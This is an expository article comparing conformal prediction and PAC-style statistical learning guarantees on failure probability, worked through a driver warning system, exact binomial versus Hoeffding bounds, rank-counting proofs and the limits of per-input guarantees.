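# Conformal and statistical learning guarantees on failure probability when test cases are not independent

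## What question do the two guarantees answer?

Engineers often tune a machine learning system on past examples and then need to know how often it will fail on new ones. Statistical learning theory and conformal prediction each provide a bound that holds for any data distribution. Under a statistical learning guarantee, also called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the finished system's failure rate is below a chosen level with high confidence. Conformal prediction ranks each new case against past cases by how unusual it looks. Under a conformal guarantee, the probability of failure on one new case is below a chosen level. The difference between bounding the system's failure rate and bounding the probability of one failure matters most when new cases come in sequences, such as successive moments of one car journey, and one failure may make others more likely.

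### A warning system for drivers

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021; workshop version 2022, journal version 2023) describes a system that has to alert a driver before a dangerous situation develops. A model forecasts how the car and the traffic around it will move, and a score turns the forecast into a number. In the paper's driving tests, the score is a distance to other road users that treats those straight ahead as closer than those to the side. A situation counts as dangerous if the true future score, with no corrective action, would fall below a set limit. The system has only the forecast, which may be wrong, so the engineers need a cut-off for the forecast score below which the alert sounds.

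A failure is a dangerous situation without an alert. False alarms do not count as failures, but they still matter, because a system that always sounded the alert would never fail and yet be useless. Luo and colleagues aim to keep the false alarm rate low in practice, but their guarantee covers only missed alerts.

Under this definition, only dangerous situations can show whether the system misses them, and they are expensive to collect. Luo and colleagues ask whether about 30 could be enough to tune a useful system with a provable failure level of 5%. Their driving experiments used roughly 50 to 70.

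The calibration set consists of the n labelled examples of dangerous situations that the engineers use to set the cut-off. The test sequence consists of the N dangerous situations that the system meets afterwards. Each of these has a failure indicator, F<sub>1</sub> to F<sub>N</sub>, which equals 1 if no alert sounds and 0 if one does. If a driver meets four dangerous situations and gets no warning of the third, the sequence of indicators is 0, 0, 1, 0. The target failure level, ε, is the failure probability that the guarantee allows, for instance 5%.

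Both guarantees limit the probabilities of these zeros and ones but don't determine the actual sequence, so a system with a valid 5% guarantee can still miss the first danger it encounters.

### Independent cases and exchangeable cases

The first numerical example in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) comes from a 1900 exercise in which Emanuel Czuber's students drew balls from an urn. The urn held six balls, numbered 1 to 6, and the students put each ball back after noting its number. Each ball therefore had a one-sixth probability of being drawn every time, and earlier draws gave no information about the next. Such draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

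Now suppose the students had kept each ball out. Before the first draw, the probability that the second ball will be number 1 is still one sixth. That probability falls to zero if the first ball is number 1 and rises to one fifth if it is any other ball, so the draws are no longer independent. They keep a weaker kind of symmetry, because all 720 orders in which the six balls can come out are equally probable. Variables with this symmetry are called exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

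I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence of independent draws is the product of their individual probabilities, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Exchangeable data are not always i.i.d., since draws from an urn without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

Whether driving data are i.i.d. depends on how they are sampled. If an engineer samples many scenes at random and takes one short snippet from each, the snippets are i.i.d. Successive snippets from a single scene share the road, the weather and the driver, so they are not independent. They are generally not exchangeable among themselves either, since two neighbouring moments resemble each other more than two distant ones and shuffling them would destroy that pattern. Luo and colleagues address this case, with calibration snippets from many scenes and test snippets from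 one. Their conformal guarantee needs only that each test snippet, taken singly, be exchangeable with the calibration set, a condition they call marginal exchangeability.

### Two coins that always agree

Suppose two coins each land heads half the time but always land the same way up. The marginal probability of an event is its probability without considering any other event, so for heads on either coin it is ½. The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen. For two heads it is also ½, whereas for two ordinary coins it would be ¼. The conditional probability of one event given another is their joint probability divided by the marginal probability of the known event. Given heads on one coin, the probability of heads on the other is therefore ½ ÷ ½ = 1, compared with ¼ ÷ ½ = ½ for ordinary coins.

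Marginal probabilities give no information about agreement, so someone who watched only one coin of the pair could never find out that the coins agree.

The same arithmetic applies to missed alerts. Suppose a system has a 5% marginal probability of missing each of two dangerous situations. If the misses are independent, the system misses both with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and neither with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. If it always misses both or neither, those probabilities are 5% and 95%. The expected number of misses is 0.1 in either case, but the dependence makes missing both twenty times as probable and also makes missing neither more probable.

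### The contrast as Luo and colleagues draw it

Luo and colleagues compare the two guarantees through the failure indicators. Under the statistical learning guarantee, they assume that all the calibration and test data are i.i.d., so the failure indicators are also i.i.d., each equal to 1 with the same small probability. Under the conformal guarantee, each indicator also equals 1 with small probability, but the test cases may depend on one another, so a failure in one situation might raise or lower the probability of a failure in the next.

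They do not consider the possible correlation between failures a fault of the conformal method. In their view, if situations on the road are correlated, a warning system's failures must be too, and a guarantee that assumes independent situations does not apply. Correlated failures matter little to an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but they matter more to a company with a large fleet, since several of its cars might fail to give alerts at the same time.

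The journal version adds that the conformal guarantee "always holds", while the statistical learning guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the calibration data are misleading. Conformal calibration sets can be misleading too, but the conformal guarantee has no δ because its probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, including misleading ones.

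An invented example makes the point concrete. Suppose that the luck of the draw leads the engineers to one of two cut-offs, with equal probability. With the cautious cut-off the system misses 1% of dangerous situations, and with the lax one it misses 9%. The marginal failure probability is then

½ × 1% + ½ × 9% = 5%,

and a conformal guarantee at ε = 5% is true. Yet no car on the road has a system that fails 5% of the time. The realised failure rate, meaning the failure probability of the system actually deployed with its calibration set held fixed, is either 1% or 9%. A statistical learning guarantee at ε = 5% would be true here only with δ = 50%. To bring δ down to zero the engineers would have to raise ε to 9%.

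Nothing in this example depends on how the test situations relate to one another, so the numbers would be the same for a driver who faced only one situation. The example of the two coins that always agree used no calibration data.

### Two questions, not one

So the contrast conflates two questions. The first is whether the probability averages over both possible calibration sets and new cases, or only over new cases with the calibration set fixed. The second is how the test cases depend on each other.

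Researchers in conformal prediction acknowledge that their guarantee averages over training sets as well as test examples. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, call the probability "unconditional" and explain that if a fresh training set and a fresh test example are generated many times, the prediction will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of the repetitions. They concede that the scheme is artificial, since in practice nobody collects a new training set for every prediction. Shafer and Vovk make the same point with bets. A person can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on a 95% prediction before anyone has seen the data, but may want to withdraw the offer once the past examples are known. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the averaged property, which they call marginal coverage, and treat the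 version with the training data fixed as a separate problem.

The definitions in Luo and colleagues' journal version are less clear. For both guarantees, they refer to "the learned function" and write that a failure indicator equals 1 with some probability ε′ smaller than ε. In the statistical learning guarantee, ε′ is the failure rate of one particular system. A reader could easily assume the same of the conformal guarantee, but there ε′ cannot be one system's failure rate because their proof takes the probability over the calibration data together with the new case.

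The terms "marginal" and "conditional" make the confusion worse because both are ambiguous. "Marginal" can mean that one test case is considered without the others, as with the coins, or that the probability averages over the calibration data. A marginal failure probability is marginal in both senses. A failure probability can be conditional on the calibration set or on a failure in the previous situation, and a result about one does not by itself imply anything about the other.

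The table below separates the two matters. Throughout, we assume that the calibration examples are i.i.d. and that each test case, considered individually, comes from the same distribution and is independent of the calibration set.

| | Test cases independent of one another | Test cases dependent on one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Averaged over calibration sets** | Each case fails with probability at most ε. All the cases share one cut-off: does that alone make their failures correlated? | Each case fails with probability at most ε. How many failures can come together? |
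| **Calibration set held fixed** | With confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ε and the failures are independent. How many examples does this take? | Does the bound on the failure rate survive, and what becomes of the independence? |

Luo and colleagues compare the lower left cell with the upper right. This is reasonable for a robotics engineer choosing between two sets of assumptions and results. But the comparison changes both the averaging and the dependence, so it cannot show which one causes correlated failures, or whether a fixed calibration set would help a driver whose dangerous moments all come from one scene.

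### Origins

The two rows of the table have separate histories. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) asked when a computer can learn a yes-or-no rule from examples in a feasible number of steps. It required that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned rule miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. Valiant used h for both bounds but remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise; these are the δ and ε of today's PAC guarantees. Valiant's learned rule never says yes wrongly and errs only by missing positives, much as a warning system fails only by missing dangers. Conformal prediction grew out of *Learning by Transduction* (1998), in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik sought a measure of confidence for the predictions of the support vector machine, a classification method. They assumed i.i.d. data and focused on predicting a single new case directly from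 past examples, without first stating a general rule. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the full theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005, second edition 2022), where validity at first requires i.i.d. examples and later chapters relax the requirement. The parameters still reflect these different starting points, since, as Gammerman and Vovk observe, results about general rules usually carry both an ε and a δ, while results about the next case carry only an ε.

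## What does a statistical learning guarantee promise?

The statistical learning guarantee can be written as a single line about p, the realised failure rate of the finished system. The engineers' procedure has an (ε, δ) guarantee if, for every distribution the data might have,

P(p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The P in this line is a probability over calibration sets, while p is a probability over future cases. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) calls this a "double layer of nested probabilities". The line means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the engineers get a system that fails on a future case with probability at most ε.

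If ε = δ = 5% and 1,000 teams of engineers follow the same procedure, each with its own calibration set, then on average at least 950 of them get a system that misses no more than 5% of future dangers. The other teams get a system that misses more than 5%, and they can't tell this from their own calibration data.

Neither parameter can be zero. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that even a large sample may contain none of the very rare "corner cases", and that poor "luck of the draw" can leave a learner with unrepresentative examples. According to Hulsman (2022) in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, statisticians have studied this kind of guarantee since the 1940s under the name of tolerance regions.

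### Checking a fixed rule

The guarantee is easiest to derive when the engineers fix the rule before they look at the calibration examples and use the examples only to check it. Suppose the n examples are independent dangerous situations and the rule misses k of them.

One derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. It limits the probability that the observed miss rate, k/n, falls below the true rate p by a margin t or more:

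P(k/n ≤ p − t) ≤ e<sup>−2nt²</sup>.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With confidence 1 − δ, then, p is less than k/n + t. If the rule misses nothing, k/n is zero and the engineers need t to be no larger than ε, which requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 5% this is 2.996/0.005, or 600 examples after rounding up. Luo and colleagues use the same derivation to show how many examples a statistical learning guarantee requires.

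The other derivation needs no general inequality. A rule that misses dangers with probability p catches n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. So the engineers can certify a rule with a clean record as soon as

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> ≤ δ.

Since 0.95<sup>58</sup> is 5.1% and 0.95<sup>59</sup> is 4.8%, 59 examples are enough.

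The exact method also works when the rule has missed some examples. The upper limit on p is then the largest failure rate at which k or fewer misses in n examples would still have probability at least δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which Langford (2005) recommends in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* for reporting the error rates of classifiers. The table gives the number of examples each method needs to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

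| Misses among the examples | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 59 |
| 1 | 639 | 93 |
| 2 | 677 | 124 |

The engineers have to fix n in advance. Suppose they test 59 examples, see one miss, and collect 34 more, hoping to reach 93 without a second miss. A rule that misses exactly 5% of dangers would pass at one of the two stages with probability 7.5%, more than the 5% they meant to allow.

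Passing a test of 59 examples is also difficult unless the rule hardly ever fails. A rule that misses 4% of dangers meets the 5% target, but it has only a 9% chance of catching 59 in a row. Certifying such a rule with any reliability takes more than a thousand examples, because there must be enough data to distinguish a 4% miss rate from a 5% one.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here

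Under both methods, if p exceeds ε, the bound on the probability of seeing no failures in n examples has the form e<sup>−cn</sup>. Hoeffding's inequality gives c = 2ε², while the exact calculation gives c = ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is close to ε. At ε = 5%, these are 0.005 and 0.051. The exact calculation therefore needs only about 2ε times as many examples as Hoeffding's inequality, as Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, and the gap widens as the target gets stricter. At ε = 1%, Hoeffding's inequality needs 14,979 examples and the exact calculation needs 299.

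Langford attributes the difference to variance. A failure indicator that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0475 when p is 5%. The observed failure rate therefore fluctuates much less when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality has the same margin for every p, so the margin must be wide enough for p = 50%, where the variance is greatest.

The Hoeffding inequality does quite well when the error rate is closer to one half. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 test cases. The 90% interval for its true error rate is 26% to 50% with the Hoeffding margin and 30% to 47% with the exact calculation.

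Luo and colleagues describe the Hoeffding margin as the tightest possible up to constants. That is wrong for rare failures, because a factor of 2ε is not a constant. This error inflates the statistical learning side of their comparison with conformal prediction.

Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for quantities other than zeros and ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a safety certificate for AI regulators that averages robustness scores over many inputs. These scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so the binomial formula does not apply, and the proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. A missed alert is a yes-or-no event, so it doesn't need Hoeffding's inequality.

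### Thirty dangerous situations, all caught

Luo and colleagues motivate their work with a fixed warning system that has caught all 30 of the dangerous situations in a sample. They say that this cannot prove a failure rate below 5% with high confidence, and the exact method confirms it. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)<sup>30</sup> equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> = 9.5%.

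A system that missed 5% of dangers would catch 30 in a row with probability 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%, so catching all 30 is weak evidence that a system misses fewer than 5%.

The limit is approximately 3/n, because ln 20 is very close to 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For robots with no failures so far, *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

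Greater confidence requires relatively few extra examples. With ε at 5%, lowering δ from 10% to 5% raises the requirement from 45 clean examples to 59, and lowering it to 1% raises the requirement to 90. Lowering ε requires far more, because the number of examples grows roughly as 1/ε. Aviation rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per working hour, according to Levy and Perl. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion per run by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

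### Choosing the rule on the same examples

Engineers who tune a system choose a rule from a family because it does well on the calibration examples, and this selection can invalidate a calculation that assumes the rule was fixed in advance. Suppose they try 100 rules that err independently, each of which misses 6% of dangers. Any one rule has a 2.6% chance of catching all 59 examples, but the chance that at least one does is 93%. The engineers would then pick that rule and wrongly certify that it misses at most 5% of dangers.

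Zhou and Wang measured the effect in simulations of a detector that accepts some inputs and abstains on the rest. They chose the most permissive cut-off whose error rate on 200 calibration examples stayed within a 5% limit. The detector exceeded that limit on new data in 49% to 73% of runs, depending on how common errors were. When they applied the exact bound and corrected for the selection, the detector never exceeded the limit, but it accepted less than 5% of inputs on average.

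The standard remedy is uniform convergence, a bound that holds for every rule in the family at once, and so for whichever one the engineers pick. If the family is finite, they can get such a bound by dividing δ by the number of rules. Zhou and Wang do this for 200 candidate cut-offs with ε = 5% and δ = 10%, which raises the number of clean examples they need from 45 for a fixed rule to 149.

An infinite family needs another measure of size, usually the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points to which the family can assign yes and no in every possible combination. Rules with a single threshold have a VC dimension of 1, the lowest of any family with more than one rule. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) includes the short proof, which is that a threshold can label any one point yes or no, but cannot label two points in the wrong order. For example,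 if lower forecast scores mean more danger, a warning system with one cut-off cannot sound the alert at a high score and stay silent at a lower one.

For missed alerts, the engineers can get a stronger guarantee than the general theory gives. Suppose they set the cut-off just above the highest forecast score among the n dangerous calibration examples, so that the alert would have sounded for all of them. Let θ be the score that a fraction ε of dangerous situations exceed. If at least one of the n examples scores above θ, the cut-off is also above θ, and the system misses at most a fraction ε of dangers. The realised failure rate can exceed ε only if all n examples score at or below θ, which has probability (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

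This is the formula for a fixed rule, so 59 examples are again enough. Luo and colleagues expect finding a good cut-off to take as many examples as checking one, "if not more", but here it takes the same number. This method may cause more false alarms, since one unusual example can push the cut-off up. Zhou and Wang could not use the shortcut because their error rate is a fraction of accepted inputs, and that fraction can rise or fall as the cut-off moves.

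In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) used the proof checker Lean to prove the result for a single learned threshold. Their example is a blood test that can err only by missing patients who have the disease. They also found a gap in the argument given in two textbooks, which choose θ so that exactly a fraction ε of cases lie beyond it. Such a θ may not exist if many cases share the same score, but the bound still holds with a more careful choice of θ.

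### A thousand future dangers

Nothing said so far about p requires the future cases to be independent of one another. The other half of Luo and colleagues' definition, that the failures are independent, comes from assuming i.i.d. test cases, and no amount of calibration data can replace that assumption.

If test cases are i.i.d. and the system is fixed, the number of failures among N cases has a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure on each case (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). For 1,000 dangerous situations and a failure rate of 5%, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is √47.5, or 6.9. A fleet operator can therefore expect between 36 and 64 missed alerts about 95% of the time.

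Much larger numbers are extremely improbable. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that the fraction of failures reaches some level a above p:

P(at least aN failures) ≤ e<sup>−ND</sup>, where D = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The quantity D measures how far a is from p and, unlike Hoeffding's margin, accounts for the small variance of rare failures. For 100 or more failures, a is 0.10 and p is 0.05, so D is 0.0207 and the bound is e<sup>−20.65</sup>, about one in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.7%. If p is below 5%, the probability of 100 or more failures is even lower.

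The proof uses independence in one step. It takes the expected value of e<sup>λS</sup>, where S is the number of failures and λ is a positive number chosen later to make the bound as tight as possible. e<sup>λS</sup> is a product with one factor for each of the N cases, and independence makes its expected value equal to the product of the factors' expected values. If the cases are dependent, this step fails and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

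### Where the guarantee stops

If the calibration set was one of the misleading ones, the guarantee puts no limit on p. The failures would still be independent of one another, but if p were 20%, a thousand dangers would lead to about 200 missed alerts. Since p is at most ε with probability 1 − δ and could otherwise be as high as 1, its average over calibration sets, the marginal failure probability, is at most ε + δ − εδ, a bound that Hulsman also derives. For ε = δ = 5%, the bound is 9.75%.

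The 95% confidence describes the test procedure, so δ is not the probability that a particular certified system is bad. If every system submitted for a 59-example test had a failure rate of 6%, about one in 39 would pass, and every certificate would be false. Estimating the probability that a certified system is bad would require some prior idea of how good the submitted systems are.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of input. Suppose a tenth of dangerous situations happen at night, and the system misses half of those and none by day. Its overall failure rate is 5%, as certified, but its failure rate at night is 50%. Zhou and Wang found a similar spread in a detector of AI-generated images. With a cut-off certified for an overall error rate of 20%, the error rate was at most 2% for images from two generators and between 23% and 30% for images from two others.

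The calibration examples must be independent too, and Langford calls this the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. In simulation, engineers can come close to enforcing it. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the failure rate of control software, restarts the simulator in a fresh random state before every episode so that nothing carries over. *Physical AI* warns that physical trials often share a setup or an operator. Fifty-nine snippets from a handful of drives may provide much less evidence than 59 independent ones. Some theorems cover dependent examples, but they require assumptions about how quickly the dependence fades.

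Dependence among the test cases can make the number of failures vary more, but it has less effect on the bound. As long as each case comes from the same distribution and is independent of the calibration set, it still fails with probability p, and the expected number of failures in 1,000 cases is still 1,000p. But suppose the 1,000 cases consist of 20 independent driving scenes with 50 dangerous moments each, and the system misses either all the moments in a scene or none of them. If p is 5%, there is a 26% chance that the system misses at least two scenes, which means at least 100 failures, twice the expected number.

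## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and why does it hold?

A conformal guarantee can use the same cut-off as the statistical learning guarantee, the highest forecast score among the n dangerous calibration examples, but it bounds a different quantity. With p again standing for the realised failure rate, the conformal guarantee at level ε is

E(p) ≤ ε,

where E is the average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. This average is the marginal failure probability.

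### Counting ranks

Suppose the engineers have 19 dangerous calibration situations and a driver then meets one more. Assume that the 20 forecast scores are exchangeable and that no two are equal. Swapping the new score with any of the other 19 leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so each score is equally likely to be the highest. Exactly one score is the highest, so each has a probability of 1/20. The system misses the new danger if and only if the new score is the highest, so the probability of a miss is exactly 5%.

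This proof works for any distribution of scores and for any forecasting model, good or bad. It also shows that the new score is among the top k of the n + 1 scores with probability k/(n + 1), because every rank is equally likely. Engineers with more examples can therefore lower the cut-off to the k-th highest calibration score, as long as k/(n + 1) is no more than ε. The table shows the result for ε = 5%.

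| Dangerous calibration examples | Cut-off | Marginal failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | None: the alert always sounds | 0 |
| 19 | Highest score | 1/20 = 5% |
| 30 | Highest score | 1/31 = 3.2% |
| 39 | Second highest score | 2/40 = 5% |
| 59 | Third highest score | 3/60 = 5% |

Tied scores can only make a miss less likely, because the alert also sounds when a score equals the cut-off.

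The proof requires the scoring to treat all n + 1 situations alike. A model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, so the calibration examples, like the new case, must be ones the model wasn't trained on. Luo and colleagues calibrated on driving scenes that they had not used to train their forecaster. Setting data aside like this is called split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for each possible outcome of the new case, each time with the new case included.

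Choosing a score after looking at the calibration examples also breaks the symmetry. Suppose the engineers try 100 scores on the same 19 situations, where each score is independent random noise between 0 and 1, and keep the one with the lowest cut-off, hoping for fewer false alarms. The resulting system misses about 24% of dangers, averaged over calibration sets.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm in Luo and colleagues has four lines. It takes a set of past situations, each with its forecast and its true outcome, and the forecast for a new situation. It also has a setting η, which the engineers choose slightly below their target ε. (Luo and colleagues write ε for the setting and ε* for the target.)

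1. Keep the forecast scores of the past situations that turned out to be dangerous, and discard the rest. Let n be the number kept.
2. Count the kept scores that exactly equal the new score, and draw a random whole number U between 0 and that count.
3. Compute q = (number of kept scores below the new score + U + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Sound the alert if q is at most 1 − η. Otherwise stay silent.

The number q is the new score's rank, counted from the bottom and divided by n + 1, with U breaking any ties at random. If the new score is higher than 27 of 30 kept scores and ties with none, q is 28/31, or 90%, and the alert sounds at any setting below 9%. If it is higher than all 30, q is 1 and the alert does not sound.

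When the new situation is dangerous, q is equally likely to take each of the n + 1 values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1. The system misses the danger if q is above 1 − η. The number of values above that line is η(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one value, and each value has probability 1/(n + 1), so the marginal failure probability is at most

η + 1/(n + 1).

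This is Luo and colleagues' Proposition 1. To reach a target of ε, they set η = ε − 1/(n + 1), which is positive only if n is greater than 1/ε − 1. A 5% target therefore needs at least 20 dangerous examples. With 19, η is zero and the alert always sounds, although 19 are enough by the rank count. For 19 examples and η = 5%, the bound is 10%, twice the true probability of 5%. Subtracting 1/(n + 1) makes the cut-off stricter than necessary only when ε(n + 1) is a whole number, as it is at 5% for 19, 39 or 59 examples.

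No other rank-based method can work with many fewer examples. Unless the system always sounds the alert, it can stay silent at some rank, and a dangerous situation has that rank with probability 1/(n + 1). If this probability is more than ε, the system must sound the alert at random some of the time at that rank. Luo and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate of any such system is at least 1 − ε(n + 1), and they conjecture that the same limit applies to rules that use more than the ranks. With nine examples and a 5% target, at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alert.

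In practice they recommend about 1.5/ε − 1 dangerous examples. For a 5% target that is 29, so 30 examples would be enough by this rule.

In its general form, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels for a new case. It computes a nonconformity score for the case paired with each label, and rejects a label if its score is higher than nearly all the calibration scores. A warning system has two labels, safe and dangerous, and sounds the alert unless the method rejects "dangerous". The forecast score can serve as the nonconformity score because a high forecast score is unusual for a dangerous situation.

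### Calibrating within a category

The algorithm first discards the safe examples because a failure can only happen in a dangerous situation. If 1% of all situations were dangerous, a system that never sounded the alert would be right 99% of the time, so a guarantee averaged over all situations would be useless to a driver. Calibrating on one category of cases gives a guarantee for that category. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction.

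The rank proof still works within a category, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show by fixing which positions in the sequence hold dangerous situations. Shuffling only the cases in those positions keeps every safe case in place. It is one of the reorderings that leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the dangerous cases are exchangeable among themselves.

Since safe examples have no effect on the cut-off, dangerous situations can be far more common in the calibration data than on the road. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe examples from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and the results hardly changed. The dangerous examples must still be of the same kind as the dangers on the road, so near misses staged on a test track would probably not qualify.

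Categories can also be finer. The earlier system missed half of all dangers at night and none by day. With separate cut-offs for night and day, the marginal failure probability would be at most 5% in each. Each category needs at least 19 dangerous examples, because with fewer the alert would always sound in that category. The engineers must also fix the categories before they look at the calibration data.

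### What a poor score costs

The rank proof does not require the forecast to be accurate. Luo and colleagues tested the guarantee on a robot arm, with a system that must warn when the arm is about to fail to pick up an object. Its score is a neural network's predicted probability that the grasp will succeed. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful ones. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and gave false alarms for 4%.

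They then mixed random noise into the score. More noise led to more false alarms, but the miss rate stayed within its bound, even when they replaced the score entirely with noise. The false alarm rate was then between 90% and 95%.

A dangerous situation's noise score has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of 20, so the 95% guarantee holds. But noise has the same distribution in safe situations as in dangerous ones, so an alert that sounds in 95% of dangerous situations also sounds in 95% of safe ones. False alarms become rare only if safe situations mostly score higher than dangerous ones. They did in the nuScenes tests, where the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

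A low miss rate is therefore no evidence that the forecasting model is good, so the model is better judged by its false alarm rate.

### Several test cases from one scene

The rank proof compares the calibration cases with a single new case. It never mentions a second one, so it needs no assumption about how two new cases relate to each other. This is why Luo and colleagues need only marginal exchangeability. Stated precisely, the condition is that for each j from 1 to N, the sequence

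calibration case 1, …, calibration case n, test case j

is exchangeable. Nothing in it restricts the joint distribution of test cases 1 to N.

Suppose the engineers choose 19 driving scenes at random and take one dangerous moment from each as the calibration set. A driver then passes through another random scene, which has several dangerous moments. Any one of these, together with the calibration set, gives 20 moments from 20 random scenes. Before anyone looks at the scores, there is no reason to expect the driver's moment to rank higher or lower than the others, so it has the highest score with probability 1/20. The same argument applies to each of the other dangerous moments in the driver's scene.

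These moments are nevertheless dependent. A parked lorry might hide a cyclist from the forecasting model throughout the scene, and then all the moments would have misleadingly high scores. In the extreme case, the forecast score stays the same for the whole scene, so the system misses all the scene's dangers with probability 5% and none with probability 95%, like the two coins that always land the same way. Each moment still has a marginal failure probability of 5%.

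The engineers have to pick moments the same way in the calibration scenes and the test scene. If they calibrated on randomly chosen dangerous moments but always tested on the first danger in a scene, the 20 scores might not be exchangeable, because a first danger may be harder to foresee than a later one. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues drew one trajectory at random from every scene, for both calibration and testing.

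Marginal exchangeability allows all the test cases to come from one scene, but not all the calibration cases. Suppose all 19 calibration moments came from a single scene and had nearly the same score. A moment from a different scene would then score higher than all of them about half the time, because each of two random scenes is equally likely to have the higher score. The marginal failure probability would be about 50%, ten times the target.

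### What the 5% averages over

A 95% conformal prediction set contains the true value 95% of the time on average, as Angelopoulos told a reader of the blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*. The average is over the inputs, the outcomes and the calibration data, so a method may do badly in one part of the input space if it does well enough in another.

The conformal guarantee, E(p) ≤ ε, limits the average of the failure probability p over calibration sets, while P(p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ limits how often p exceeds ε. Both are theorems that hold whenever their own assumptions do, although Luo and colleagues remark that only the conformal guarantee "always holds".

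The conformal guarantee is no more certain than the statistical learning guarantee. In the latter, 1 − δ is the probability only of the event p ≤ ε, so the fair comparison is with the same event under conformal calibration. There too, p can exceed ε, and E(p) ≤ ε alone gives no useful lower limit on the probability that it does not. With a 5% target, for example, if p were 5.05% for 99 of every 100 calibration sets and zero for the other, the average would be just under 5%, yet 99% of the systems would exceed the target.

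### Why no useful guarantee covers every input

An average over test cases can also hide large differences between inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right for more than 95% of older patients. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly their age, symptoms and family history.

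Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can give such a guarantee for every distribution when the inputs vary continuously. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues also applies to the warning system. For any forecast, however safe it looks, we can imagine a world that differs from the real one only in that exactly this forecast comes up once in a billion situations and danger always follows. A guarantee for every input and every distribution must hold for this forecast in the imagined world, so the alert must sound for it there with probability at least 95%. But a calibration set of ordinary size would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the system must sound the alert for this forecast with almost the same probability in the real world, where danger may never follow it.

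The argument applies to any forecast, so the alert must sound at least 95% of the time whatever the forecast is. The false alarm rate is then at least 95%, no better than with a score of pure noise. For numerical predictions such as the doctor's, the ranges therefore have infinite expected length.

The proof depends on the exact input not appearing in the calibration data. If there are only a few possible inputs, each can have its own cut-off, as night and day can. Methods that assume the outcome changes smoothly with the input can also approach a guarantee at every input as the data grow, but they are not valid for every distribution.

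Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker demand would help, such as a failure rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to lower the overall target to 0.5%. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, its failure rate would be at most 0.5% ÷ 10%, or 5%. For the warning system, this raises the minimum number of dangerous examples from 19 to 199. They proved that, for numerical predictions with continuous inputs, no method can do substantially better than this kind of fix. When no two cases in a sample have the same input, any set of cases can be picked out by its inputs, so a guarantee for every group has to cover the group made up of the hardest cases. Methods can do better if the guarantee only has to hold for a restricted family of groups, such as groups of patients who resemble one another.

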